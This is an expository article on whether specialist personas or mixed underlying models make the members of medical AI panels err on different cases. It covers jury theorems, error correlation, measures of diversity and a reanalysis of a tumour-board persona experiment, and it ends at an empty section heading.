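# Specialist personas and different underlying models as sources of diversity in medical AI panels

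## What medical AI panels are and how their members are made to differ

A medical AI panel is a group of language-model agents that judge the same medical case and whose opinions a program combines into one answer. An agent here is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Some panels use copies of a single model, each instructed to answer as a different kind of doctor. Others use models from several companies. In both kinds, as in a human committee, people hope that one member will catch what another has missed. This can happen only if the members make mistakes on different cases.

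### Models, prompts and chance

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Training on a large body of text sets the network's weights, which are its internal numbers. Any medical knowledge the model has is stored in these weights, which do not change between conversations. The prompt is the text that a user or program supplies, such as a case history, a question, or instructions about the form of the answer.

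A persona is a prompt that tells the model to answer as a particular professional, such as a cardiologist. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies in which agents argue with one another, defines a persona more broadly as the characteristics that shape how an agent reasons and argues, apart from its function in the debate. In practice, developers write these characteristics into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. A persona does not change the weights of the agent's underlying model, which is the trained network that produces the agent's answers. A panel whose members all run on one underlying model is a same-model panel.

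The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because the program that runs it usually samples, meaning that it draws the next fragment of text at random from the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest candidates. If the network assigns candidate *i* a score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z_i*/*T*). For example, if a model about to name a drug gives citalopram a probability of 70% and propranolol 30% at temperature 1, about three runs in ten will name propranolol. At temperature 0.5 that share falls to about 15%, and near temperature zero it is close to 0%. The model computes each new fragment from the text so far, including the fragments already drawn, so a chance word early in an explanation can change everything after it.

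Researchers use this variation by asking one model the same question several times with the same prompt and taking the majority answer, a method called self-consistency or repeated sampling. This method is also the natural control for personas. Two members of a same-model panel may disagree because of their personas or because of random variation between runs, and only a comparison with the same number of runs without personas can separate the two causes.

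### The tumour board as a template

Hospitals take difficult cancer cases to a tumour board, a regular meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a diagnosis and a plan. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) calls the multidisciplinary team, the wider practice that includes tumour boards, the natural clinical analogue of an AI panel. The board's members have trained for years in different fields, and they bring different evidence. The radiologist has read the scans, the pathologist has looked at the tissue under a microscope, and the surgeon has examined the patient. Because a misread scan and a misread slide have largely unrelated causes, one specialist's finding can expose another's mistake.

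Even so, the evidence on human teams is mixed. In the oncology reviews that Bokov and colleagues summarise, team discussion often changed how doctors managed a patient, but the size of the effect depended on how complete the information was, who sat on the team, and how the hospital organised the work. A changed plan is not necessarily better, and Bokov and colleagues warn against treating consensus as a measure of quality.

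Most AI panels copy the form of the meeting without the two conditions behind it. Bokov and colleagues point out that most medical-agent studies create specialists through prompting, with no dedicated training and no external check of an agent's competence. The members of a typical panel also read the same written case.

### One case through a role-based panel

*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied design, includes an exam question that illustrates the procedure. A 23-year-old student has monthly episodes of chest discomfort, breathlessness, shakiness and sweating. He fears having one in public and avoids leaving home. His physical examination is normal. The task is to choose the best drug for long-term management from five options: citalopram, lithium, lorazepam, propranolol or quetiapine.

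The program first prompts the model to assign the question to five fields of medicine. For this case the model returned cardiology, psychiatry, pulmonology, endocrinology and neurology. (A similar prompt picks two fields from the answer options, for agents that go through the options one by one.) The program then sends the question to the model once for each field, opening with "You are a medical expert in the domain of" and the field's name. The cardiology agent found a cardiac cause unlikely and pointed to drugs of citalopram's class. The endocrinology and neurology agents also pointed to these drugs, but wrote in terms of hormone regulation and the autonomic nervous system respectively. The pulmonology agent considered hyperventilation and wrote in favour of propranolol. Oddly, the psychiatry agent, whose field the case belongs to, wrote about quetiapine as a treatment for rare endocrine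 disorders that resemble anxiety.

The model is then prompted to act as an assistant and merge the analyses into one report. The first version recommended citalopram together with propranolol, a combination that was not among the question's options. Each agent then read the report and answered only yes or no. The cardiology and neurology agents voted no, and the other three voted yes. A no vote leads to a request for changes and a rewritten report, and this repeats until every agent approves or the program has made five attempts. In this example, the revised report recommended only citalopram. Finally, the model is prompted to read the final report and choose the letter of an option.

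Tang and colleagues chose this case to show a correction, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it works. They ran each panel entirely on one OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including the report writing and the final decision. They also set the temperature to 1.0, so even five agents with identical prompts would sometimes have disagreed.

Two later designs established the rest of the pattern. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a moderator agent to rate the case as low, moderate or high in complexity. A recruiter agent then assigns a single primary-care clinician, a team of specialists who discuss the case in rounds, or a sequence of teams that pass reports along, and a final agent writes the answer. In Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC; Chen and colleagues, 2025), several doctor agents discuss a case under a supervisor, the agent that moderates the discussion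 and writes the panel's final answer.

The original version of MAC ran on GPT-4 with four doctor agents, according to *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)*, and Chen and colleagues tested it on 302 case reports of rare diseases. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it with three doctor agents and describe the protocol. The doctor agents take turns in a fixed order. At each turn, an agent receives the whole conversation and the supervisor's latest feedback, then submits a ranked list of ten diagnoses with a brief justification. The discussion ends when the supervisor judges that the list has settled, or after 13 turns, the original's limit.

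A supervisor has more power than a chairperson who counts votes, since it can drop a diagnosis that most of the doctor agents favour or keep one that a single agent proposed. It is also another run of a language model, so it can make the same mistakes as the members. Panels still use supervisors. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* describes a panel for patients with a torn aorta in which agents with the personas of a cardiovascular surgeon, an anaesthesiologist and a neurologist report to a supervisor agent.

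### Five ways for members to differ

The smallest difference between two panel members is random sampling, which can lead the same model with the same prompt to give different answers to the same case. A persona adds a difference in instructions. It needs only one line of text and no second supplier, which partly explains its popularity.

Members can also run on different underlying models. In a mixed-vendor panel, the models come from different companies, so members differ simultaneously in training data, network design and the later tuning that shapes how a model responds. Yuan and colleagues built a mixed-vendor panel from OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet. They removed the specialist roles and gave all three doctor agents the same generic instructions, to separate any effect of mixing vendors from any effect of personas.

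Models from the same family can also differ in their training. A developer can continue training a general model on medical text, or on text from one specialty. This changes the model's weights, so it is closer to a doctor's residency than a persona is. Few medical panels use models trained this way.

Finally, the members may work from different evidence. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) says that agents in multi-agent systems typically perceive only part of the situation and have to communicate to reach their common goal. Medical panels like MedAgents do not limit each agent's view in this way, though some designs move towards it. In *MAM* (Zhou, Song and Shen, 2025), an assistant agent searches the web and passes a summary to the specialists, while a radiologist agent forms its opinion from the patient's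 data without that summary. *RareAgents* (2024) gives each physician agent a long-term memory and a set of medical tools, so two agents on the same model can end up working from different facts.

Panels often combine these differences. A panel may give its members personas, tools and separate tasks all at once, which makes it unclear which of these changes caused a gain in accuracy.

Motger and colleagues surveyed debate among AI agents in all fields, including medicine. Of the 151 approaches they identified, 53.6% gave the agents distinct personas, 27.8% mixed underlying models within a debate, and 81.5% ran every agent on the same model (the last two figures add up to more than 100% because some studies tried both). Personas are thus about twice as common as mixed models as a source of variety. The survey also found that researchers seldom test persona diversity as a separate variable,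 so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

### Exam questions and case reports

Nearly all the evidence on medical panels comes from two kinds of test. The first is multiple-choice exam questions. MedQA uses questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, with four or five options each and 1,273 questions in its test set. MedMCQA uses four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Scoring is easy because a program only has to compare letters, but samples are often small. Tang and colleagues drew 300 questions from each dataset, which at an accuracy near 80% gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Exam questions also include all the relevant information in a paragraph, so a specialist has no private evidence to contribute.

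Fixed options also affect the study of errors. When a question has four options, two members that both answer wrongly will pick the same wrong option a third of the time, even if they choose independently and at random among the three wrong ones. Exam writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, which raises this rate. Agreement on a wrong option therefore doesn't by itself prove that two members share a flaw.

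The other kind of test provides a case report and requires a ranked list of possible diagnoses. RareBench covers rare diseases, and Yuan and colleagues used three of its subsets, with 40, 88 and 370 cases. The usual measure is recall at *k*, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries. In the smallest subset, one case changes recall by 2.5 percentage points. DiagnosisArena contains 1,113 complex case reports from ten medical journals and measures how often the correct diagnosis is ranked first or in the top five. Yuan and colleagues used only the 165 cases published in 2024, to reduce the chance that the cases were in the models' training data. All three models were released in 2025, however, so their training data could still include these cases.

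Chance agreement is much rarer in open-ended diagnosis, because the list of possible diseases is long, but scoring is harder because differently worded diagnoses may refer to the same disease. Yuan and colleagues scored answers mainly with o4-mini and found that it penalised those more specific than the reference. In one case, the models answered primary Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease, with transformation to lymphoma, while the reference label was only primary Sjögren syndrome. A physician who reviewed that subset of cases counted the longer answer as correct because the patient's night sweats supported it. Such scoring decisions change which cases count as errors, and therefore any estimate of how much two members' errors overlap.

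Both kinds of test can help show whether a persona changes which cases a model gets wrong or only how it writes. Transcripts alone cannot settle this. For example, when Tang and colleagues gave their panel a question about the fluid that surrounds an embryo, the model selected a dermatology agent among others, and that agent wrote about the fluid's importance for the skin of the fetus. The persona changed the text, but the transcript doesn't show whether it changed the errors. Finding out would require running the dermatology prompt and a plain prompt more than once each on several hundred questions, then checking whether the missed questions differ more between the two prompts than between two runs of the plain prompt.

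## How correlated errors limit what a panel can correct

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied jury votes and gave probability theory's oldest answer to the question of how much a panel gains when its members miss different cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and each member is right or wrong independently of the others, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty.

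If three panel members are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases and makes about half as many errors as a single member. With five such members, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and with nine, it is right in 98.0%.

Exam questions usually have more than two options, so the correct answer can win without a majority. In a panel of five, two correct votes win if the other three members choose three different wrong options, but lose if all three choose the same one. In a panel of three, a correct majority still requires at least two members to be right, so the two-option arithmetic still applies.

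Panel members who never communicate can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who do not influence one another can still have causes in common, such as the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, or the same distracting conditions. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels the common cause is a single body of evidence that every member sees. This is the case for a medical AI panel reading one case report. If the report leaves out a drug that the patient takes, no member can consider it. Members that run on the same model also share its weights, including anything it learned wrongly.

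### Members that share some of their errors

In a simple model of errors with a common cause, all three members share a single answer with probability *r*, and that answer is right 80% of the time. Otherwise, they judge independently, each with the same 80% accuracy. The correlation between any two members' errors is then *r*, which is their covariance, *r* × 0.8 × 0.2, divided by the variance of each member's errors, 0.8 × 0.2.

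At *r* = 0.7, the majority is right in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 89.6% = 82.9% of cases, so its gain over a single member falls from 9.6 percentage points to 2.9. Adding members helps little because it can only improve the vote in the 30% of cases that the members judge independently. Even with an unlimited number of members, the majority would be right in only 86% of cases.

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* members whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation *r*, the number is

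*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, while a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Three members whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 therefore reduce variance only as much as 3/2.4 = 1.25 independent members would, and adding more members with that correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families on language tasks and found them equivalent to 2.18 independent models.

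An effective number of 1.25 describes how much an average fluctuates. A majority vote is not an average, so the number does not mean that the panel votes like 1.25 people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that even for averages of raw errors, the formula gives a true ratio of variances only if all members' errors have the same variance, which in practice means similar error rates.

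*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) is a standard reference on correlated voters. According to Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Ladha found that Condorcet's conclusions hold under some positive correlation, provided the average correlation stays below a limit. The limit becomes stricter as the jury grows.

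Kaniovski's results show that a majority's accuracy can vary widely even when each member's accuracy and the pairwise correlations are fixed. Three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with pairwise correlations of 0.2, can have a majority that is right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. The same calculation for three members who are each right 80% of the time, with correlations of 0.7, gives a range of 75.2% to 84.8%. The majority reaches the top of this range if it is right every time the members split, and falls to the bottom, below the accuracy of a single member, if the lone dissenter is right every time. The shared-draw figure of 82.9% is one possible value within this range.

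A cleverer way of combining answers might seem to be the remedy. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that it has a limit too. In their model each member has a hidden score on every case, partly common to all members and partly its own, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If the hidden scores have correlation *ρ* and each member has accuracy *α*, the error rate of an unlimited panel under the best possible combination rule is

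Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is above zero whenever *ρ* is. For members at 80% and *ρ* = 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for twelve models on MedMCQA questions, the floor is about 13%. Hidden-score correlations are not interchangeable with correlations between right and wrong answers: at this accuracy, 0.55 on the hidden scale corresponds to only about 0.33 on the other.

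A panel can do better than it would with independent errors if its members tend to err on different cases. If three members with 80% accuracy never erred on the same case, each pair's errors would have a correlation of −0.25, and the majority would always be right. This is hard to achieve in medicine because some cases are difficult for nearly everyone.

### Why hard cases produce correlation

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and each member gets 95% of them right. The other 20% are hard, and each member gets 20% of those right. Each member's overall accuracy is again 80%. On any given case, the members judge independently.

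Their errors still correlate. Two members are both right in 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 73% of cases, compared with 64% if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by the variance of 0.16 gives a correlation of about 0.56. When one member is wrong, the case is more likely to be hard, so a second member is more likely to be wrong too.

The majority is right on 99.3% of the easy cases but only 10.4% of the hard ones, or 81.5% overall. On the hard cases the vote does worse than a single member, because most members are usually wrong and outvote the occasional right answer. Overall accuracy drops to 81.1% with five members and would fall back to 80% with a very large panel, which would get every easy case right and every hard one wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that voters who are competent on average are likely to be wrong on misleading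 cases, and that Condorcet's theorem can't hold for those cases.

This example closely describes repeated sampling. Two runs of one prompt share only the case and the model's chance of getting it right, and their errors correlate because that chance varies from case to case. A majority vote can correct occasional errors on cases the model usually gets right, but not errors on cases it usually gets wrong.

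A persona or a different underlying model can do more only if it changes which cases are hard. Suppose three members are each as accurate as before and 20% of cases are still hard for each, but the hard cases for one member are unrelated to those for the others. The correlation disappears and the vote's accuracy returns to 89.6%. If no case is hard for more than one member, it reaches 95.0%.

The correlation between two panelists' errors depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, so it needs a baseline from the same cases. Suppose a cardiologist persona and a neurologist persona make errors with a correlation of 0.56. This would be good evidence of diversity if two runs of the same model without personas had a correlation of 0.80, but poor evidence if they also had a correlation of 0.56.

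Comparisons between models can use a baseline that accounts for item difficulty. Kohli sorted the test items into three groups by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors among the items within each group. Shuffling preserves each model's error rate and the effect of human-rated difficulty but removes any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, so human-rated difficulty is not the main cause. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a language model, so the remaining correlation could come from items that are hard for most models but not for people.

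All of these calculations also assume that members vote separately. When members read each other's answers, one can adopt another's mistake. Kaniovski reviews earlier models in which jurors follow an opinion leader, or in which each vote depends on the votes before it. In the second kind, the sequence of votes can get stuck on the wrong option. The turn-taking in MAC is more like these models than like Condorcet's jury.

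### When disagreement reduces error

In machine learning, a group of models whose outputs a program combines is an ensemble. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between an ensemble's error and the disagreement within it. It applies to numerical estimates that the program averages, with error measured as the squared distance from the true value:

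ensemble error = average member error − ambiguity.

Ambiguity is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the ensemble's estimate. For example, three models might estimate a patient's ejection fraction as 44, 50 and 62 when the true value is 50. Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The models' squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, with an average of 60. The ensemble's estimate is 52, and the ambiguity is 56. The ensemble's squared error is 60 − 56 = 4.

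A developer can calculate the ambiguity from the members' estimates alone, even on cases that nobody has diagnosed. But more ambiguity helps only if the members do not become less accurate. If the third estimate were 80 instead of 62, the ambiguity would rise from 56 to 248, but the average member error would rise from 60 to 312, and the ensemble's error from 4 to 64. A persona that pushes a model towards unusual answers could have this effect.

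Krogh and Vedelsby suggested increasing disagreement by mixing different kinds of networks or by training networks on different data. Both methods change the trained networks, which a persona does not. In a small experiment, they trained five networks of identical design on 200 examples of a simple mathematical function. When they withheld a different 40 examples from each network, the ensemble's error was the same as when every network trained on all 200. The extra disagreement seems to have only offset the accuracy that individual networks lost by training on less data. In other set-ups, they found that withholding data could help or hurt.

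The formula does not apply to votes. In a panel of three, the vote corrects the member who is wrong if the other two are right, but discards the correct answer if only one member is right. The members disagree to the same extent in both cases, so we cannot tell from the number of split votes whether a panel is correcting errors or suppressing correct answers.

### How to measure differences between members

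Two members can give the same answer with different explanations, as the endocrinology and neurology agents did in the MedAgents example. Two members can also give different wrong answers, as they would if one chose propranolol and the other quetiapine for the patient in that example. A panel of three can correct a member's wrong answer only when the other two members answer correctly. Measures of diversity vary in which of these differences they detect.

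Embedding distance estimates how much two answers differ in meaning, regardless of whether either is right. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the distance is measured between the lists. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts, then tested them on ten sets of questions with known answers. On a scale where zero means chance, the average score for shared wrong answers was 0.141 among the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.139 among the least similar, so embedding distance alone was almost useless for predicting shared errors. Another text measure, which uses a compression program to detect common patterns in the order of characters, predicted them better. With that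 measure, the score for shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two members agree in a share *A* of cases and would agree in a share *C* by chance, kappa is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*). Kappa computed on members' answers includes agreement on correct answers, so accurate members can have a high kappa even when their errors are unrelated. Suppose two members each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, make errors independently, and pick among the wrong options at random. They agree on 81.3% of the questions. If they use the four letters equally often, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.75.

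Researchers can instead apply kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. When two members have equal error rates, kappa then equals the ordinary correlation coefficient, called phi for binary data. When their error rates differ, kappa and phi differ too, and Kohli prefers phi because kappa mixes how common errors are with how closely they are linked. But phi can be moderate even when one member can never correct another. If one member errs on 10% of cases and a second errs on those same cases plus another 20% of all cases, the second is wrong whenever the first is, yet phi is only 0.51 and kappa 0.41.

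Neither coefficient, when applied to right and wrong answers, shows whether two members who both err give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the share of matching answers among the questions that both models get wrong. The level expected by chance is one third on four-option questions and 12.7% on a test in which most questions have ten options. This measure leaves out how often both members are wrong. It also becomes unreliable for strong models, because they have few shared errors to compare. Two members who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would on average both be wrong on fewer than one question in a sample of 300.

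Tieman and Markou combine the two pieces of information in one score. They run each model five times on every question, which gives each pair of models up to 25 pairings of runs per question. Among pairings in which at least one run is wrong, they calculate how often both give the same wrong answer. They then subtract a chance level and rescale the result. The chance level allows for tempting wrong options, based on how often the other models in the study choose the same ones. But it uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not remove the effect of hard cases. In the easy-and-hard example, members whose wrong answers match half the time would score about 0.20 even though they judge every case independently.

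Jaccard overlap is the number of cases that two members both solve divided by the number that at least one solves. Lower values suggest that the members complement each other, but the measure depends heavily on accuracy. Two independent members at 95% accuracy have an overlap of 0.90, while two members at 80% with an error correlation of 0.7 have an overlap of 0.89. The pairs score nearly the same, though only the second pair shares errors beyond chance.

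The at-least-one-correct rate is the share of cases that at least one member gets right. It is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the members' answers can reach, even a supervisor that always picks the best one. The table compares it with the accuracy of the majority vote for four of the three-member panels described above, all with members that are right 80% of the time.

| Panel | Error correlation | Majority right | At least one right |
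|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| One shared draw in 70% of cases | 0.70 | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| Same hard cases for all members | 0.56 | 81.5% | 89.8% |
| No case hard for more than one member | −0.14 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The panel whose members share their hard cases has a higher at-least-one-correct rate than the shared-draw panel, but its majority vote is less accurate. When any member gets a hard case right, usually only one does, and the majority vote discards that answer. A high at-least-one-correct rate is useful only if the panel has a way to identify which member is correct.

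Random variation also raises the at-least-one-correct rate. If one member is 80% accurate, adding a second that guesses at random among four options lifts the rate to 85% without adding any medical knowledge. For the same reason, three personas will nearly always have a higher rate than one answer without a persona, so here too the control is three runs without personas.

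## What a specialist persona changes in a model's answers and internal processing

The simplest way to test a persona is to compare a model's accuracy with and without it. Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for 162 roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. According to *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure in GPT-5* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026), the roles did not consistently improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it. The same paper cites work by Kong and colleagues (2024) in which role prompts improved reasoning when the role suited the problem.

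These averages do not show whether two personas miss the same questions, which is what matters for a panel.

### Medical titles and exam scores

Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, tested six models on medical exam questions in seven roles: medical student, resident, expert doctor, American doctor, China doctor, emergency doctor and surgeon. Only the last two name a field of medicine. Each role prompt combined the title with some background or guidance on behaviour. For comparison, the models also answered with a neutral instruction and with an irrelevant sentence such as "This is a sentence." The irrelevant sentence is a useful control because almost any added text can change some of a model's answers.

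The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU-Med (the medical parts of a general knowledge test). Accuracy with a role differed from accuracy with the neutral or irrelevant text by less than two percentage points on MedQA and MedMCQA, and hardly at all on MMLU-Med.

Accuracy varied slightly with the title a model was given, but titles implying more medical expertise did not consistently produce higher scores. On MedQA, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 72.3% as a medical student, 70.7% as an expert doctor and 70.1% as a surgeon. GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a medical student, 78.2% as an expert doctor and 81.1% as an American doctor, its best title. DeepSeek-R1 stayed between 88.8% and 89.8% under every title.

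These scores are good evidence against the idea that giving a model a more prestigious title improves its medical accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about diversity, because Liang and colleagues report each role's accuracy but not how much the roles' wrong answers overlapped.

### Three oncologists from one model

Stifini and colleagues compared personas case by case, using 100 cases that the tumour board at University Hospital Tübingen had discussed between March 2022 and December 2023. There were 20 cases each of oesophageal, gastric, pancreatic, hepatobiliary (liver and bile duct) and colorectal cancer. Half were first presentations and half were follow-ups. For each case, GPT-5 received an anonymised copy, in German, of the record the board had used, including the question the board had to answer.

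The model answered each case in three separate runs, as a surgical oncologist, a medical oncologist (who treats cancer mainly with drugs) and a radiation oncologist. In each run, it had to choose the next step in treatment in one or two sentences and could not refer the patient to a tumour board. A majority vote then combined the three answers.

Two further prompts covered the whole board at once. In the first, the model acted as a complete tumour board and gave a single recommendation. In the second, which I call the three-expert prompt, the model wrote the reasoning of a surgeon, a medical oncologist and a radiation oncologist in turn, then a consensus, all in one output.

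Two board-certified reviewers sorted every recommendation into one of nine categories, such as surgery, systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body, including chemotherapy) or active surveillance. They agreed on 93.6% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. An answer counted as correct if its category matched the real board's decision, or any one of the board's options if it had accepted several.

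The surgical and medical personas each matched the board in 84 cases and the radiation persona in 78. The whole-board prompt matched it in 83, the three-expert prompt in 82 and the vote in 87. The six results did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.133).

The personas did change the wording. Surgical content, such as whether a surgeon could remove the tumour, appeared in 94% of the surgical persona's answers. The medical and radiation personas included content from their own specialties in 98% and 99% of answers. Stifini and colleagues found no correlation between such content and agreement with the board, but their test was very unlikely to detect one because only six surgical answers, two medical answers and one radiation answer lacked specialist content.

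Specialist wording did not keep the personas within their specialties. The surgical persona made treatment decisions that belong to another specialty, such as naming a chemotherapy regimen, in 61% of its answers, compared with 56% for the radiation persona and 38% for the medical persona. The prompt partly forced this by not allowing referrals. The real board chose systemic therapy for 29 of the 100 patients, and the surgical persona could match that decision only by recommending drugs.

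This may also explain why answers with both specialist and cross-disciplinary content matched the board 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.5% for answers that stayed within the specialty. Stifini and colleagues suggest that a persona which draws on several fields works like a compressed tumour board. The comparison can't separate that effect from differences between patients, since only some cases call for combined treatment.

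The surgical and medical personas recommended their own specialty's treatment slightly more often than the other personas did. The surgical persona recommended surgery in 25% of cases, compared with 23% for the radiation persona and 21% for the medical persona. The medical persona recommended systemic therapy in 35% of cases, compared with 32% for the surgical persona and 30% for the radiation persona. These differences of two to five cases in 100 could easily come from random variation between runs, but they go in the direction the roles would suggest.

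### The cases that all three personas missed

All three personas recommended the same category in 72 cases. Cohen's kappa between pairs of personas ranged from 0.72 to 0.79. Stifini and colleagues report a maximum of 0.90 between roles, but that figure compares the surgical persona with the vote, which includes the surgical persona's own answer. Kappa also includes agreement on correct answers, so the errors need to be analyzed separately.

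The vote was wrong in 13 cases. At least one persona was right in only two of these, so all three were wrong in the other 11. Together with the study's counts of how often one persona was right and another wrong, this determines how many cases each combination of personas got right.

| Personas that matched the real board | Cases |
|---|---|
| All three | 71 |
| Surgical and medical | 8 |
| Surgical and radiation | 4 |
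| Medical and radiation | 3 |
| Surgical only | 1 |
| Medical only | 2 |
| Radiation only | 0 |
| None | 11 |

If the errors were independent, all three personas would be wrong together in 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.22 = 0.56% of cases. The actual rate is about 20 times as high. The correlation between two personas' errors is 0.63 for surgical and medical, 0.62 for surgical and radiation, and 0.56 for medical and radiation. With independent errors, a majority of the three would be right in 91.5% of cases.

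At least two personas were right in only 86 cases, one fewer than the vote's published score. The difference comes from a tie. Stifini and colleagues define the vote when two or three personas choose the same category, but not when all three differ. Entropy, which measures the spread of the three answers, is 0 bits when all agree, 0.918 when they split two to one, and 1.585 when all differ. The reported average of 0.277 bits, with 72 unanimous cases, requires 25 two-to-one splits and 3 cases in which all three differed. In one of those 3 cases, only the surgical persona was right, yet the vote counted as correct, so the tie must have gone to the surgical persona.

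By the same count, at most two of the 11 joint failures can be three-way splits, because the tie just described was the third such split. So in at least nine, two or more personas recommended the same wrong category. It is uncertain how often all three did, because the board sometimes accepted more than one option, so the personas could disagree and all be right.

At least one persona was right in 89 cases, so even a perfect choice among the three answers would have been right in only two more cases than the vote. Discussion could in principle produce an answer that no persona gave at first, but this experiment did not test that.

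None of this proves that a shared underlying model caused the joint failures, because difficult cases alone could produce a similar number. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, the members judge each case independently, yet all three fail in 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 10.3% of cases, which is close to the 11% in Tübingen. Difficulty did vary in the real data. Depending on the prompt, agreement with the board was 95–100% for oesophageal cancer but 65–80% for colorectal cancer.

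A tumour board's decision is also an imperfect reference, because it is an expert consensus and another treatment may be equally defensible. Boards weigh factors that written records capture poorly, such as whether a frail patient could withstand an operation. When all three personas disagree with the board for such reasons, the table shows three errors although there may have been none. Some of the 11 cases may therefore be disagreements between sound opinions.

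The experiment also had no repeated-sampling arm, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement in the other 28 cases, or of the vote's small gain, came from the personas rather than from chance.

One hundred cases are too few to show that the prompts perform equally well. The vote was right and the whole-board prompt wrong on seven cases, and the reverse was true on three. That gives the vote an advantage of four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +10. Stifini and colleagues calculated a power of 0.41 or less for 14 of their 15 pairwise comparisons, so those tests would usually have missed a true difference of the size observed. They nevertheless interpreted the non-significant overall test as genuine convergence. The joint failures are better evidence of similarity because they do not depend on a test failing to find a difference.

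### More distinct text, the same accuracy

Stifini and colleagues also compared the roles' answers by measuring the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between roles was 0.81 to 0.84 for the separate personas and 0.65 to 0.76 in the three-expert prompt. Decisions outside each role's specialty were also less common in the three-expert prompt, falling from 61% to 20% for the surgeon, from 38% to 7% for the medical oncologist and from 56% to 6% for the radiation oncologist.

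The embeddings varied most along a direction called the first principal component. The role accounted for 4.9% of the variation along it with separate personas and 55.4% with the three-expert prompt. Yet the three-expert prompt matched the real board in 82 cases, two fewer than the surgical persona alone.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the measure used. With separate personas, the first principal component held only 6.4% of the variation, so it leaves out most of the differences between the texts. In the full embedding space, the distance between the roles' average positions grew by a third to a half, from 0.19–0.24 to 0.29–0.33. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also measures how much the roles' distributions differ, ranged from about 0.02 to 0.10 under both kinds of prompt.

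A plausible reason for the clearer separation is that the tasks differed. A separate persona had to decide the patient's treatment alone, whereas each expert in the three-expert prompt only contributed a perspective, and the decision came from the consensus at the end. The model also wrote the second and third experts' sections with the earlier ones already in the text, even though the prompt called the three lines of reasoning independent. Seeing the earlier sections makes it easy to leave chemotherapy to the medical oncologist and radiotherapy to the radiation oncologist.

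Stifini and colleagues argue that real differences between agents will need separate contexts, independent inference and explicit ways of resolving conflict. In their experiment, though, the separate personas had separate contexts and produced the more similar texts. Separate contexts stop one member from copying another but don't give any member new knowledge. The case for the other changes they propose, such as different training or access to different documents, does not depend on this experiment.

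### Masking the units that respond to a role

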